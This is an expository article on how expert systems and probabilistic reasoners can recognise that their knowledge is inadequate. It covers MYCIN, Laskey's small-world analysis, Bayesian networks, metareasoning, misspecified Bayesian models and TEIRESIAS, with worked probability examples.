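# How reasoning systems can recognise that their own knowledge is inadequate

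## What it means for a knowledge base to be inadequate

A reasoning system is a program that draws conclusions about particular cases from a knowledge base. The knowledge base is everything the program has received or learned about its domain, whether as rules, probabilities or trained weights. Every knowledge base covers a limited part of the world. When a case falls outside that part, the program usually still computes an answer, which can look no different from an answer to a case inside it.

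An early example is MYCIN, an expert system (a program meant to reproduce a specialist's skill in a narrow field) developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Users entered the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and MYCIN applied its rules to recommend antibiotics. McCarthy (1984) noted in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that if a user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

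No part of MYCIN had malfunctioned. Used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. It also attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses. But its variables could refer only to things like bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It had no variables for illness or death, so no rule could check whether the drug would work before the patient died.

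MYCIN's one crude defence was to reply "unrecognized response" when a user typed the name of a bacterium that it did not recognise. Cholera got past this check because MYCIN recognised the name, though it lacked knowledge of what the disease does to people. McCarthy called such systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limitations. Some of the experts he consulted would have accepted selling MYCIN to doctors if someone kept its database current, but others thought it was nowhere near usable because it did not know its limits. Maintaining a database is easier than getting a system to notice, from its own inputs and calculations, that a case lies outside what it knows. Designers of rule-based systems built partial checks for this, and later researchers looked for measures that would work with probabilities.

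### Small worlds and background assumptions

Every modeller has to leave some possibilities out. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out an influential theory of rational decision in 1954, used the term *small world* for the limited set of possibilities that a person considers when dealing with one problem at a time. The alternative is to plan for every contingency in one's life, and Savage remarked that nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

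Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that later users of Savage's theory forgot that it was restricted to small worlds. He says Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. This stretches the original a little, since Savage used the word for planning everything in advance, but the warning about scope seems right. Binmore compares the problem to Euclidean geometry. Greek geometers who measured triangles locally would have found angles adding up to very nearly 180 degrees. The error shows only in triangles large enough for the curvature of the Earth to matter, so measuring small ones more carefully would not have revealed it.

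*Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey 2013, first published in 1991) brought Savage's term "small world" into automated reasoning. A system's small world contains the propositions that it represents, but the relations among them often depend on a context that it does not represent. A medical program may confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease is missing from its knowledge base. Electronic jamming can put "ghost targets" on a radar screen and mislead a threat-assessment system whose knowledge base does not describe the jammer. Unforeseen weather can disrupt the sensors of a navigation system. The background assumptions in these examples are that the patient has one of the known diseases, that nobody is jamming the radar and that the weather is ordinary. The letter $q$ stands for all of a model's background assumptions together.

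A little notation makes the idea exact. The conditional probability $P(A \mid B)$ is the probability of $A$ given that $B$ holds, and it equals $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$. Let $P^a$ be the assessed model, the probability model that the system actually uses, and let $P$ be the distribution that the expert behind it would supply after taking the trouble to consider a larger world. Then, for any combination $x$ of values in the small world,

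$$P^a(x) = P(x \mid q).$$

Laskey assumes only that the expert would be happier with a system built on $P$, not that the expert has already fully specified $P$. The expert also expects $q$ to hold nearly always, since otherwise the model would not be worth building.

An uncovered case is one in which $q$ fails. It must be distinguished from a rare case, which the model covers correctly but assigns a low probability. Kim and Valtorta (2013), in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, a paper from the mid-1990s, imagine a program for classifying geological resources that receives data from the Moon. The program would assign the data a very low probability, but a naive user could not tell from this whether the rock was an unusual specimen of a known kind or something the program's model did not cover.

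### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a missing possibility, where a variable can take a value in the world that the model doesn't include. For example, MYCIN's model didn't include Legionnaires' disease, because researchers came to understand the bacterium that causes it only after the program was finished.

A model can also lack a whole variable. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, describe a system that monitors pregnancy through blood analysis and represents only the diseases that matter for pregnant women. If the blood comes from a man, the model does not cover the case. The missing variable is the patient's sex, which was easy to omit because it never varied among the patients the builders had in mind.

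In a third kind of fault, the model has all the right variables, but a probability is wrong or two dependent things are treated as independent. Laskey's definition can cover false independence if we add a variable, very probably in its normal state, given which the independence does hold. The definition fits a misjudged frequency less well, because the equation above makes $P^a$ exactly right whenever $q$ is true, whereas an expert may misjudge ordinary cases too. Such an error can also be harder to detect than a missing disease, which can ruin the answer for one patient and leave the rest unaffected. A slightly wrong frequency makes many answers slightly worse and may never stand out in any of them.

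Finally, the data may be bad because of a swapped sample, a broken sensor or a typing error. The fault is then in the input, not the knowledge base, but the system cannot reliably distinguish the two. Jensen and colleagues point out that the model treats flawed data and an uncovered case alike. For a given set of values, the evidence $e$, it computes the same $P^a(e)$ however those values arose.

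They ran into this problem while testing part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. They asked its builder, Steen Andreassen, for a complete set of normal findings, and their check reported a conflict. Andreassen then realised that he had given one signal amplitude as 200 microvolts when it should have been 540. A patient with an unusual muscle could have produced the same numbers and the same alarm, so it took someone with information beyond the numbers to tell which had happened. In the radar example, it is a matter of taste whether to call a ghost target a false reading or a correct reading of a device that the model omits.

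Some systems assemble a small model for each problem from a larger store of knowledge, so a gap in the model is not always a gap in the knowledge base. Laskey (2013), in *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment*, first published in 1990, grades exceptions by how hard they are for such a system to reach. The easiest to reach are listed with the rule they limit. Others came up while the system was constructing the rule, and it can easily regenerate them. A third group would be found only after further search. The hardest to reach are not in the knowledge base in any form.

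Laskey describes a household robot that notices a necklace is missing and builds a model in which the maid is the suspect. After a co-worker vouches for the maid's honesty, the robot searches its memory and recalls that the children were playing in the room. Its knowledge base was adequate, but its first model left out a relevant fact that the knowledge base contained. MYCIN's knowledge base, by contrast, contained nothing about death, so no search of it would have helped.

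### Bayesian networks

Much of the work on detecting these failures concerns Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a directed graph whose nodes are variables. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The product of these tables is a joint distribution over all the variables.

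Jensen and colleagues use a network about a Mr Holmes, who sits in his office and wants to know whether there is a burglar in his house. Three of its nodes are enough to show the mechanics. Burglary and Earthquake each have an arrow to Seismometer, an instrument in the house that reads 0 for no vibration, 1 for small vibrations and 2 for large ones. The joint distribution is

$$P^a(b, k, s) = P^a(b)\,P^a(k)\,P^a(s \mid b, k),$$

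where $b$, $k$ and $s$ are values of Burglary, Earthquake and Seismometer. The prior probability of a burglary, meaning its probability before any evidence arrives, is 50%, and that of an earthquake is 10% (the example takes place in a burlesque California). Suppose the seismometer reads 0.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Prior probability | Chance of a reading of 0 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.4365 |
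| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| yes | no | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 |
| yes | yes | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.4415, which is the probability of a reading of 0. Dividing each product by this total gives the posterior probabilities, which take the evidence into account. The probability that the house is quiet is 98.9%, and the probability of a burglary has dropped from 50% to about 1%.

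Now a neighbour telephones to report that the burglar alarm is ringing, while the seismometer still reads 0. If we assume that the alarm rings 99% of the time when there is a burglary or an earthquake and 1% of the time when there is neither, the same procedure gives 48% for a burglary alone, 47% for neither event and 5% for an earthquake alone. To Holmes this would look like a close call between a burglar and a false alarm. Yet under the model, the two findings had less than a 1% chance of occurring together, although neither was unusual by itself. Jensen and colleagues use their own figures to make the point that updating the probabilities does not reveal the conflict. Updating reveals a problem only in the rare case where the findings are impossible under the model, so that the total is zero and the division fails.

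### Why the posterior looks normal

The division hides the trouble. For a hypothesis $h$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P^a(h \mid e) = \frac{P^a(e \mid h)\,P^a(h)}{P^a(e)},$$

where $P^a(e)$ is the sum of the numerators over all the listed hypotheses. The posteriors therefore add up to one whatever the evidence, and they do so even if none of the hypotheses is true. Consider an invented program that knows three diseases and sees two patients.

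| Disease | Prior probability | Chance of the first patient's findings | Chance of the second patient's findings | Posterior for either patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 9.8% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 11.8% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 78.4% |

The first patient has a typical case of C. The second has a disease missing from the program's knowledge base, and all three diseases in it predict the findings badly, C least badly. The program reports 78.4% for both patients because every entry in the second patient's column is 400 times smaller than the corresponding entry in the first's, and the division cancels this factor. The sign of poor fit is in $P^a(e)$, which is 0.204 for the first patient and 0.00051 for the second, but a program that reports only posteriors discards it. A small $P^a(e)$ proves little by itself, since any sufficiently detailed set of findings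 is improbable and a rare case of C could produce the same findings, but it is a reason to investigate. Statisticians call the use of such quantities to judge whether a model fits its data model checking, which is unrelated to the formal verification of software and circuits that has the same name.

Internal consistency does not show that a knowledge base is adequate either. In a system of logical rules, a contradiction shows that some assumption is false, as Laskey notes, but a probabilistic system may never produce an outright contradiction. Kim and Valtorta add that a Bayesian network with properly formed tables always encodes some probability distribution. Such a network can be coherent and still be the wrong model for the patient.

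### Uncertainty within a model and doubt about it

The 78.4% expresses uncertainty within the model. It is the probability of disease C if the patient has one of the three diseases and the tables are right. Doubt about the model is doubt about whether both of those conditions hold. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), a paper on risk analysis, draws a similar distinction. It describes three levels of uncertainty inside formal models (about events, parameters and the choice of model) and two outside them (inadequacies that the analysts acknowledge and inadequacies they do not know about).

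Probabilities allow for unlisted exceptions, but only as an average over the cases the modeller had in mind. If birds fly with probability 0.9, the remaining 0.1 summarises all the exceptions that nobody listed, which is how Laskey describes probabilities. In her example, the probability that Tweety the bird can fly falls from 0.9 to 0.05 once we learn that Tweety is a turkey. A model without a variable for turkeys cannot represent this information, so its probability stays at 0.9.

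The uncertainty a calculation expresses differs most from the uncertainty about the calculation itself when the calculated probability is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, concerns estimates of catastrophic risk, including the risk from particle-physics experiments. It argues that choosing pessimistic parameter values is not enough, because the theory, the model or the calculation may itself be mistaken. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes its point that an expert's figure is the probability of the outcome "given that their argument is watertight", and cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. If there is even one chance in a million that the argument behind such a number contains an error, the true risk depends almost entirely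 on how likely the outcome is if the argument is wrong.

A diagnostic program has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its posterior is a probability given $q$, and it cannot compute how probable $q$ still is after the evidence has come in, because it has no model of the cases it leaves out.

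## The exact calculation and why it is usually infeasible

If a system had a model of the cases it leaves out, it could use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to trust the assessed model in the case at hand. Laskey wrote out this ideal calculation and explained why a system can hardly ever perform it. The calculation is still useful because it shows what a warning sign that takes little computation has to approximate.

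Let $\varepsilon$ be the prior probability that the background assumptions fail, so that $P(q) = 1-\varepsilon$, and let $P^o(x) = P(x \mid \text{not } q)$ be the distribution that applies when they do. Any combination of values $x$ occurs either with $q$ true or with $q$ false, so the larger-world distribution is a mixture:

$$P(x) = P(q)\,P(x \mid q) + P(\text{not } q)\,P(x \mid \text{not } q) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(x) + \varepsilon\,P^o(x).$$

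Before any evidence arrives, the second term hardly matters, because $\varepsilon$ is small. Evidence can change that. Write $\varepsilon^*$ for the probability that the background assumptions have failed, given the evidence $e$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\varepsilon\,P^o(e)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(e) + \varepsilon\,P^o(e)}.$$

Now let $t$ be something the system is supposed to work out, such as the patient's disease. Dividing the mixture for $t$ and $e$ together by the mixture for $e$ alone gives

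$$P(t \mid e) = (1-\varepsilon^*)\,P^a(t \mid e) + \varepsilon^*\,P^o(t \mid e).$$

The correct posterior is therefore a weighted average of two posteriors, and the system reports only the first. Its error is $\varepsilon^*$ times the difference between them. The answer can be badly wrong only if $\varepsilon^*$ is substantial and the two models give different posteriors for $t$.

### How evidence changes the weight

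Suppose the background assumptions fail in one case in a thousand and the assessed model gives the evidence a probability of one in a million. The table shows how $\varepsilon^*$ then depends on $P^o(e)$.

| $P^o(e)$ | $\varepsilon P^o(e)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)P^a(e)$ | $\varepsilon^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $9.99 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.91 |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $9.99 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.01 |
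| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $9.99 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.001 |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-11}$ | $9.99 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.00001 |

The assessed model finds the evidence equally improbable in all four rows. In the top row the system should almost certainly abandon the model, and in the bottom row the same one-in-a-million evidence is a reason to trust it more than before. What matters is the ratio of the two probabilities, as the odds form of the equation makes plain:

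$$\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{P^o(e)}{P^a(e)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the prior odds for the alternative are 1 to 999, so it has to give the evidence 999 times the probability that the assessed model does before the two are equally credible.

The formula also applies to the invented program that covered only three diseases and reported a 78.4% probability of disease C for a patient with a fourth. The program assigned that patient's findings a probability of 0.00051. If the fourth disease produces such findings half the time, and is the only way the background assumptions can fail, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 50% and the probability of C drops to about 40%. In practice, $P^o$ is an average over everything that could go wrong, including other missing diseases, swapped samples and typing errors. If the fourth disease accounts for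 only one failure in a hundred, and the other failures hardly ever produce these findings, $P^o(e)$ is about 0.005 and $\varepsilon^*$ is only about 1%. When a suspicion that something might be wrong is vague, its probability is spread over so many outcomes that any one of them rarely gets a high probability.

### When a better model is worth its cost

A high $\varepsilon^*$ does not by itself justify building a better model. The revision has to improve a decision by more than it costs. Let $u(a,t)$ be the value of taking action $a$ when $t$ is true, and let $a^a$ be the action that looks best under the assessed model. Judged by the better model, the gain from switching is

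$$G = \max_a \sum_t P(t \mid e)\,u(a,t) \;-\; \sum_t P(t \mid e)\,u(a^a,t).$$

$G$ is never negative, and it is zero whenever both models recommend the same action. The rule is to revise when the expected value of $G$ exceeds the value of the resources used to build and run the better model, plus any harm from the delay. The rule uses the expected value because nobody knows beforehand what the better model will recommend.

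Suppose a drug for disease C is worth 1 if the patient has C and 0 otherwise, while a broader treatment is worth 0.6 whatever the disease. The program estimates the probability of C at 78.4%, so it prescribes the drug. If the true probability is 40%, the drug is worth 0.4, and switching to the broader treatment gains 0.2. If the true probability is 77%, the drug is still the better choice, and correcting the estimate gains nothing.

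Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, a paper first published in 1993, turned this idea into a method for deciding which part of a model to work on. An analyst can sharpen the numbers, split a coarse category such as "rain" into "drizzle" and "downpour", or add a variable. Let $\mu_k$ be the expected value that the refined model will assign to action $k$. The expected value of refinement is then

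$$\text{EVR} = E\big[\max_k \mu_k\big] - \max_k E[\mu_k].$$

The first term is the value of choosing after the refinement, and the second is the value of choosing now.

Their example is a party that could be held outdoors or indoors. Outdoors is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain; indoors is worth 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. If the host's best estimate of the chance of rain is 40%, indoors is slightly better, at 0.61 against 0.60. Suppose the host expects that more careful thought would produce an estimate between 30% and 50%, with every value equally likely. An estimate below about 39% would make outdoors the better choice. Averaged over the range, the chance to change the plan is worth about 0.02, so the host should think further only if the time and effort are worth less than that.

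The method needs a probability distribution over the refined model's possible results. Poh and Horvitz expect experienced analysts to supply it, because they often have a good sense of which refinements are worthwhile. That is reasonable for a host who already knows that the uncertain quantity is the chance of rain, but much less so for a program faced with a disease that nobody has described to it.

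### The circle

Calculating $\varepsilon^*$ requires $P^o(e)$, the probability of the evidence when the background assumptions fail. To obtain it, someone has to work out how the assumptions might fail and what the evidence would look like in each case. The builders adopted the small world to avoid this work, so, as Laskey observes, the exact calculation would require revising the model in order to decide whether to revise it.

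A system can get a little way without an alternative model. No probability exceeds 1, so setting $P^o(e) = 1$ gives an upper limit:

$$\varepsilon^* \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,P^a(e)}.$$

For the program's other patient, who had a typical case of C, $P^a(e)$ was 0.204. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is about 0.5%, and the program can safely continue. For the patient with the unlisted disease the limit is 66%, and for evidence with a probability of one in a million it is 99.9%, which rules out almost nothing. The limit is therefore of little use to a program that records dozens of symptoms and test results, whose joint probability is always tiny. It also depends on $\varepsilon$, which is usually a guess.

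Past experience can also partly replace the calculation. A hospital that had revised its program after fifty similar alarms could count how often the revision changed the treatment, and use that frequency instead. This would work for familiar kinds of failure but would help little with a new kind, and a change in the patients or the equipment could make the old frequencies misleading. Laskey instead proposes comparing the assessed model with a straw model, a simple rival that nobody has to believe.

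### Searching for a better model

Suppose the alternatives exist in some form, but there are too many to compute at once. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey 2013), a paper from 1992, analyses an agent in this position that forecasts a sequence of events and can hold only two models at a time. The agent forecasts with its current model and draws another from the alternatives for comparison. After each event, it multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model gave to all the past data, and keeps the model with the larger product.

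If one model in the collection is correct, and the search keeps returning to every model, the agent's forecasts eventually match those of the correct model. The agent never has to compute the full mixture. The procedure also reproduces a familiar pattern in science, where people make small adjustments to a theory while anomalies accumulate, then suddenly adopt a very different one that explains them.

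This guarantee, however, requires the agent to remember all its past data, including variables that its earlier models ignored, so that it can score each newly drawn model. Laskey also considers a forgetful version that compares the current and new models only on a trial run of new cases. This agent never settles permanently, because an unlucky run can make it drop a correct model for a worse one. Longer trials make such mistakes rarer, but they also make the agent slower to abandon a bad initial model. The results for both versions describe the long run, but a doctor needs an answer for today's patient. For good short-run forecasts, Laskey notes, the agent needs diagnostics that use the current model's failures to suggest which model to try next.

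### Choosing what to compute

Model revision is one instance of metareasoning, the wider problem of deciding which calculations are worth making. According to *Selecting Computations* (2012), James Matheson pointed out in 1968 that decision theory could be applied to this problem, borrowing from the theory of the value of information. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea and used it to control search in an Othello program. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computations. Laskey and Lehner (1994), in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, applied the same view to model building, treating the construction and revision of small worlds as a higher-level decision problem.

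Finding the best choice at that level can be very hard, even when the agent knows all its options. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that can dig at one of three sites, for gold, silver or copper. Gold is the most valuable but has only a one-in-eight chance of being present, while silver and copper each have an even chance. Each test for a metal takes two or three units of time, and the robot has five. The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should use its remaining time to test for gold, the only metal worth more. If not, it should test for copper.

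With three sites, a person can work this out by hand. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the best first test is NP-hard when there are many sites, even if a single test reveals each site's value. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem. The related task of choosing tests to find out what state the world is in is PSPACE-hard in general, and computer scientists believe that such problems are harder still.

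Another of their results concerns a newspaper company that must divide a few hours of computing time among the delivery routes of several cities. The company knows exactly how much money each extra hour would save in each city, yet the problem is still NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed division is easy to check. These results describe the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. For example, a fast method exists if each extra hour spent on a city's routes always saves less than the one before. Still, the robot knows the chance of finding each metal and how reliable each test is. A system that suspects a missing disease knows nothing comparable, so solving the robot's problem would not be enough to solve its own.

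### Reasoning about reasoning

Metareasoning also takes time, so an agent might ask how long to spend on it, and then how long to spend on that question. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses this regress as a problem for any theory of rational choice that tries to account for the thinker's limits. One response is to relax the standards of rationality. Another is to judge the choice by the quality of the deliberation that led to it.

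Lin, Kolobov and colleagues encountered the regress in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. One of their examples is a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. More planning gives a better move but uses power and may leave the rover exposed. At each step, the rover can think for one more cycle or take the action its planner currently recommends. They proved that finding the best policy for thinking and acting takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion. This does not contradict the hardness results, because the rover only has to decide whether to continue one calculation, while the digging robot has to choose among many.

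The proof sets up the rover's metareasoning problem by running the planner to the end and recording every state it passes through. By then the rover would already have its plan, and no reason to ask whether planning was worthwhile. Lin and colleagues did not show that every method must work this way, but they could not rule it out without further assumptions. The circularity in Laskey's argument therefore appears here too, even though the rover's model is complete.

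Their practical remedy is to assume that the agent will never think again after the current step. The rover then only has to predict how much one more cycle would improve its plan. It makes the same estimate at every step, so it can still think for a long time, but it may stop too early if the plan would improve only after several more cycles.

The regress seems the least serious of these difficulties, because a designer can end it by fixing a rule at some level and accepting that the rule is imperfect. A faster computer would reduce the time the calculation takes. Neither a fixed rule nor a faster computer would supply a description of a disease that is missing from the knowledge base.

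### What recent methods take for granted

Recent work has made parts of metareasoning much more practical. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a controller that decides when, where and how a robot should plan. For instance, a robot crossing a radioactive area can stop to plan where radiation is low and then keep moving through the dangerous parts. Most of the computation takes place in training, so consulting the controller later takes little. But the method assumes that the planner has an accurate model of its environment, and Budd and colleagues describe metareasoning without such a model as a largely open problem.

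Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, relax this assumption for one simple kind of task. Their agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines without knowing how often each one pays out, so it has to learn the frequencies while deciding how far ahead to plan. They proved that an optimal agent does extra planning only if the planning will change its next choice, which greatly reduces the number of possibilities to examine. The agent is uncertain about the numbers in its model but not about the model's form, in which each machine has a fixed chance of paying out.

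The closest recent counterpart to Laskey's problem is in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small artificial world where the exact decision can be computed. A learner sees inputs numbered 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1, and random noise flips 8% of the labels. Its current models are threshold rules, under which every input from some number upwards is labelled 1. It can accept a penalty to add interval rules, under which the 1s also stop at some upper number. It can also record an exception for a single input, or wait.

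Let $p$ be the probability that the richer set of models is needed, $H$ the number of steps remaining and $c$ the price of expanding. Let $\Delta$ be the loss per step from not expanding when expansion is needed, and $\delta$ the loss per step from having expanded when it is not. Expanding now is better than never expanding if

$$H\,[\,p\Delta - (1-p)\delta\,] > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c/H + \delta}{\Delta + \delta}.$$

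With the invented values $\Delta = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.02$ and $c = 4$, and 100 steps remaining, expansion is worthwhile if $p$ exceeds 19%. This threshold rises to 48% with 30 steps remaining and 90% with 15. With 10, expansion is not worthwhile even if $p$ is 100%. No fixed threshold for $p$ is therefore right in every situation.

In one history, an interval rule had a probability of 71% and a single exception had 21%. With a penalty of 4 and 30 steps remaining, the learner did best to wait if the explanations disagreed about the next input's label. If they agreed, it did best to expand at once, because it would learn nothing by waiting.

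Li and colleagues also tested a policy that used only simple counts, such as how many inputs had repeatedly produced an unexpected label, and that made no use of the interval rules before expanding to include them. On a logarithmic score of its predictions, it lost 0.24 per episode relative to the reference policy, which used the full calculation. A policy that expanded whenever the evidence crossed one fixed threshold lost 1.19. This is good evidence that simple signs can support good decisions about revision. But the experimenters had designed the world themselves, so they could work out what a given count implied about the value of expanding. They also specified the interval rules, the penalty for expanding and the number of steps in advance.

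Other recent systems do not start with a complete list of models. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a program prompts a language model for new models when its prediction error becomes too large, then scores them against the data and keeps the best few. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that generates guesses about what its model lacks, such as an object that might exist, and plans actions to check them. These methods make the missing alternative easier to find, but they can consider only the alternatives they generate. The program in *Model Discovery Agent* also uses the size of its error to decide when to look for new models, without assessing whether a better model would be worth the effort.

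### Updating when every model is false

A system can start with many models and use Bayes' rule to choose among them, which works if one of the models is true. If they are all false, more data can make the system more confident in one of them.

Suppose a system considers two possibilities for a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives them equal prior probabilities. The coin is in fact fair, and 100 tosses produce 50 heads. The odds in favour of the 30% model are then

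$$\left(\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.2}\right)^{50} \approx 800{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The system is almost certain of a model that predicted about 30 heads, even though the observed 50 is more than four standard deviations above that. The odds show only that the 80% model fits the result even less well.

The usual measure of how far a model $P$ is from the true distribution $P^*$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P^*(x)/P(x))$ over outcomes $x$ drawn from $P^*$. In the coin example, the 30% model has the smaller divergence, and its advantage grows with every batch of tosses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. Laskey expects the search procedure in *The Bounded Bayesian* to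 behave similarly, settling on the model with the best average logarithmic score when no model in the collection is correct.

Sometimes the posterior never settles. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions it concentrates on a particular set of models, but that the set may contain several and the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. For example, if the two models of a fair coin are 30% and 70% heads, they are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for the 70% model by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 100 tosses, 55 heads and 45 tails would be an ordinary result, yet it gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for the 70% model. A later run of tails can produce equally strong odds for the 30% model, so the system keeps switching between the two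 while being nearly always confident in one of them.

We also cannot rely on the posterior to find the least bad model when one model is better than all the others. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data in which the true average of $y$ was always zero. About half the points were scattered randomly around zero, and the rest lay exactly at the origin. Their models all assumed the same amount of random scatter everywhere, so all were false. The best was also the simplest, a flat line at zero, and it had a substantial prior probability. Even so, as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complex models, whose predictions had large squared errors.

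The points at the origin caused the failure, although they lay exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the scatter was the same everywhere, ordinary updating worked very well. It failed on the original data because a blend of several false models can have a better logarithmic score than any one of them, and updating favours a better logarithmic score even while the squared errors get worse.

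Their remedy is to weaken the effect of the data by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\theta)\,P(\text{data} \mid \theta)^{\eta}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model together with its parameters. With $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary updating, and with $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen's method learns $\eta$ from the data. In one illustration with 100 points, it set $\eta$ to about 0.4 and predicted well where ordinary updating had done badly. They say it remains to be seen how often real data cause this kind of failure. A low $\eta$ can also be a rough warning that the models do not fit, but the system cannot learn from it that the scatter varies from point to point.

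## How rule-based expert systems examined their own rules

The builders of early expert systems looked for gaps in the rules because they had no probability model whose fit they could test. A MYCIN rule has a premise, a conclusion and a certainty factor, a number that shows how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. To identify an organism, MYCIN collects every rule that concludes something about its identity and tests the premises. If a premise depends on a missing fact, MYCIN looks for rules that would establish that fact, and if there are none, it asks the user. Because all the rules have the same simple form, a second program can read them as data and list what each one mentions.

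### TEIRESIAS

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a physician correct MYCIN's rules without going through a programmer. To demonstrate it, Davis deleted one rule and then gave MYCIN a patient whose diagnosis depended on that rule.

MYCIN named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert said that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus* were missing. TEIRESIAS took up the wrong answer first and displayed the rule behind it, Rule 184. This rule weakly supports *Pseudomonas* when laboratory tests show a certain type of rod-shaped bacterium and its category is unknown. The expert approved the rule but said that MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria.

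TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have established this category and marked the clause on which each had failed. One rule applied only if the result of a standard staining test was unknown, and the other only if the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The expert confirmed that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied. A rule was therefore missing, and TEIRESIAS could specify that it had to conclude from the facts of this case that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.

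The expert typed a rule with two conditions, a particular kind of blood infection and a culture taken from a normally sterile part of the body. TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with its *rule model* for the topic, a statistical summary of which attributes the premises of existing rules usually mention and which attributes tend to occur together. This model summarised six rules, in which the culture site and type of infection tended to appear with a third attribute, the organism's portal of entry into the body. The new rule lacked that attribute, so TEIRESIAS offered to add it, using the value in the patient's record, the gastrointestinal tract, and the expert accepted.

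TEIRESIAS also reported that most rules about category reach a conclusion about identity as well, but the expert declined to add one. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, the one new rule corrected all three errors. MYCIN could now work out the category, so Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule used the category to identify the two missing organisms.

TEIRESIAS relied on the physician to notice that the diagnosis was wrong, but it made the cause much easier to find. By comparing a new rule with the rule model, it could also catch a condition that the expert had forgotten to type. However, this comparison measures only whether a new rule resembles the old ones. With six examples, a coincidence in how people wrote the rules can look like a medical pattern. Davis warned that if the existing rules were wrong or unrepresentative, the program might "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". He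 also acknowledged that the suggested clause could be too narrow. Restricting the rule to infections from the gut corrects this diagnosis but may leave no rule for a similar patient infected by another route.

Davis also used the rule models to estimate where MYCIN lacked knowledge. TEIRESIAS ranked the models by the number and strength of the rules behind them, and an expert could ask it where it needed more rules. In one exchange it replied that it had only two rules for identifying enterococcus and asked the expert for another. Davis called this a first-order solution, because three or four rules may cover one subject completely while a hundred are too few for another. A topic needed at least two rules to have a model, so a topic with none could not appear in the ranking. The program also could not demand a rule for every attribute, because some attributes, such as a patient's name, cannot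 be deduced by any rule. Davis saw no easy way to work out what a knowledge base lacked by examining only its contents.

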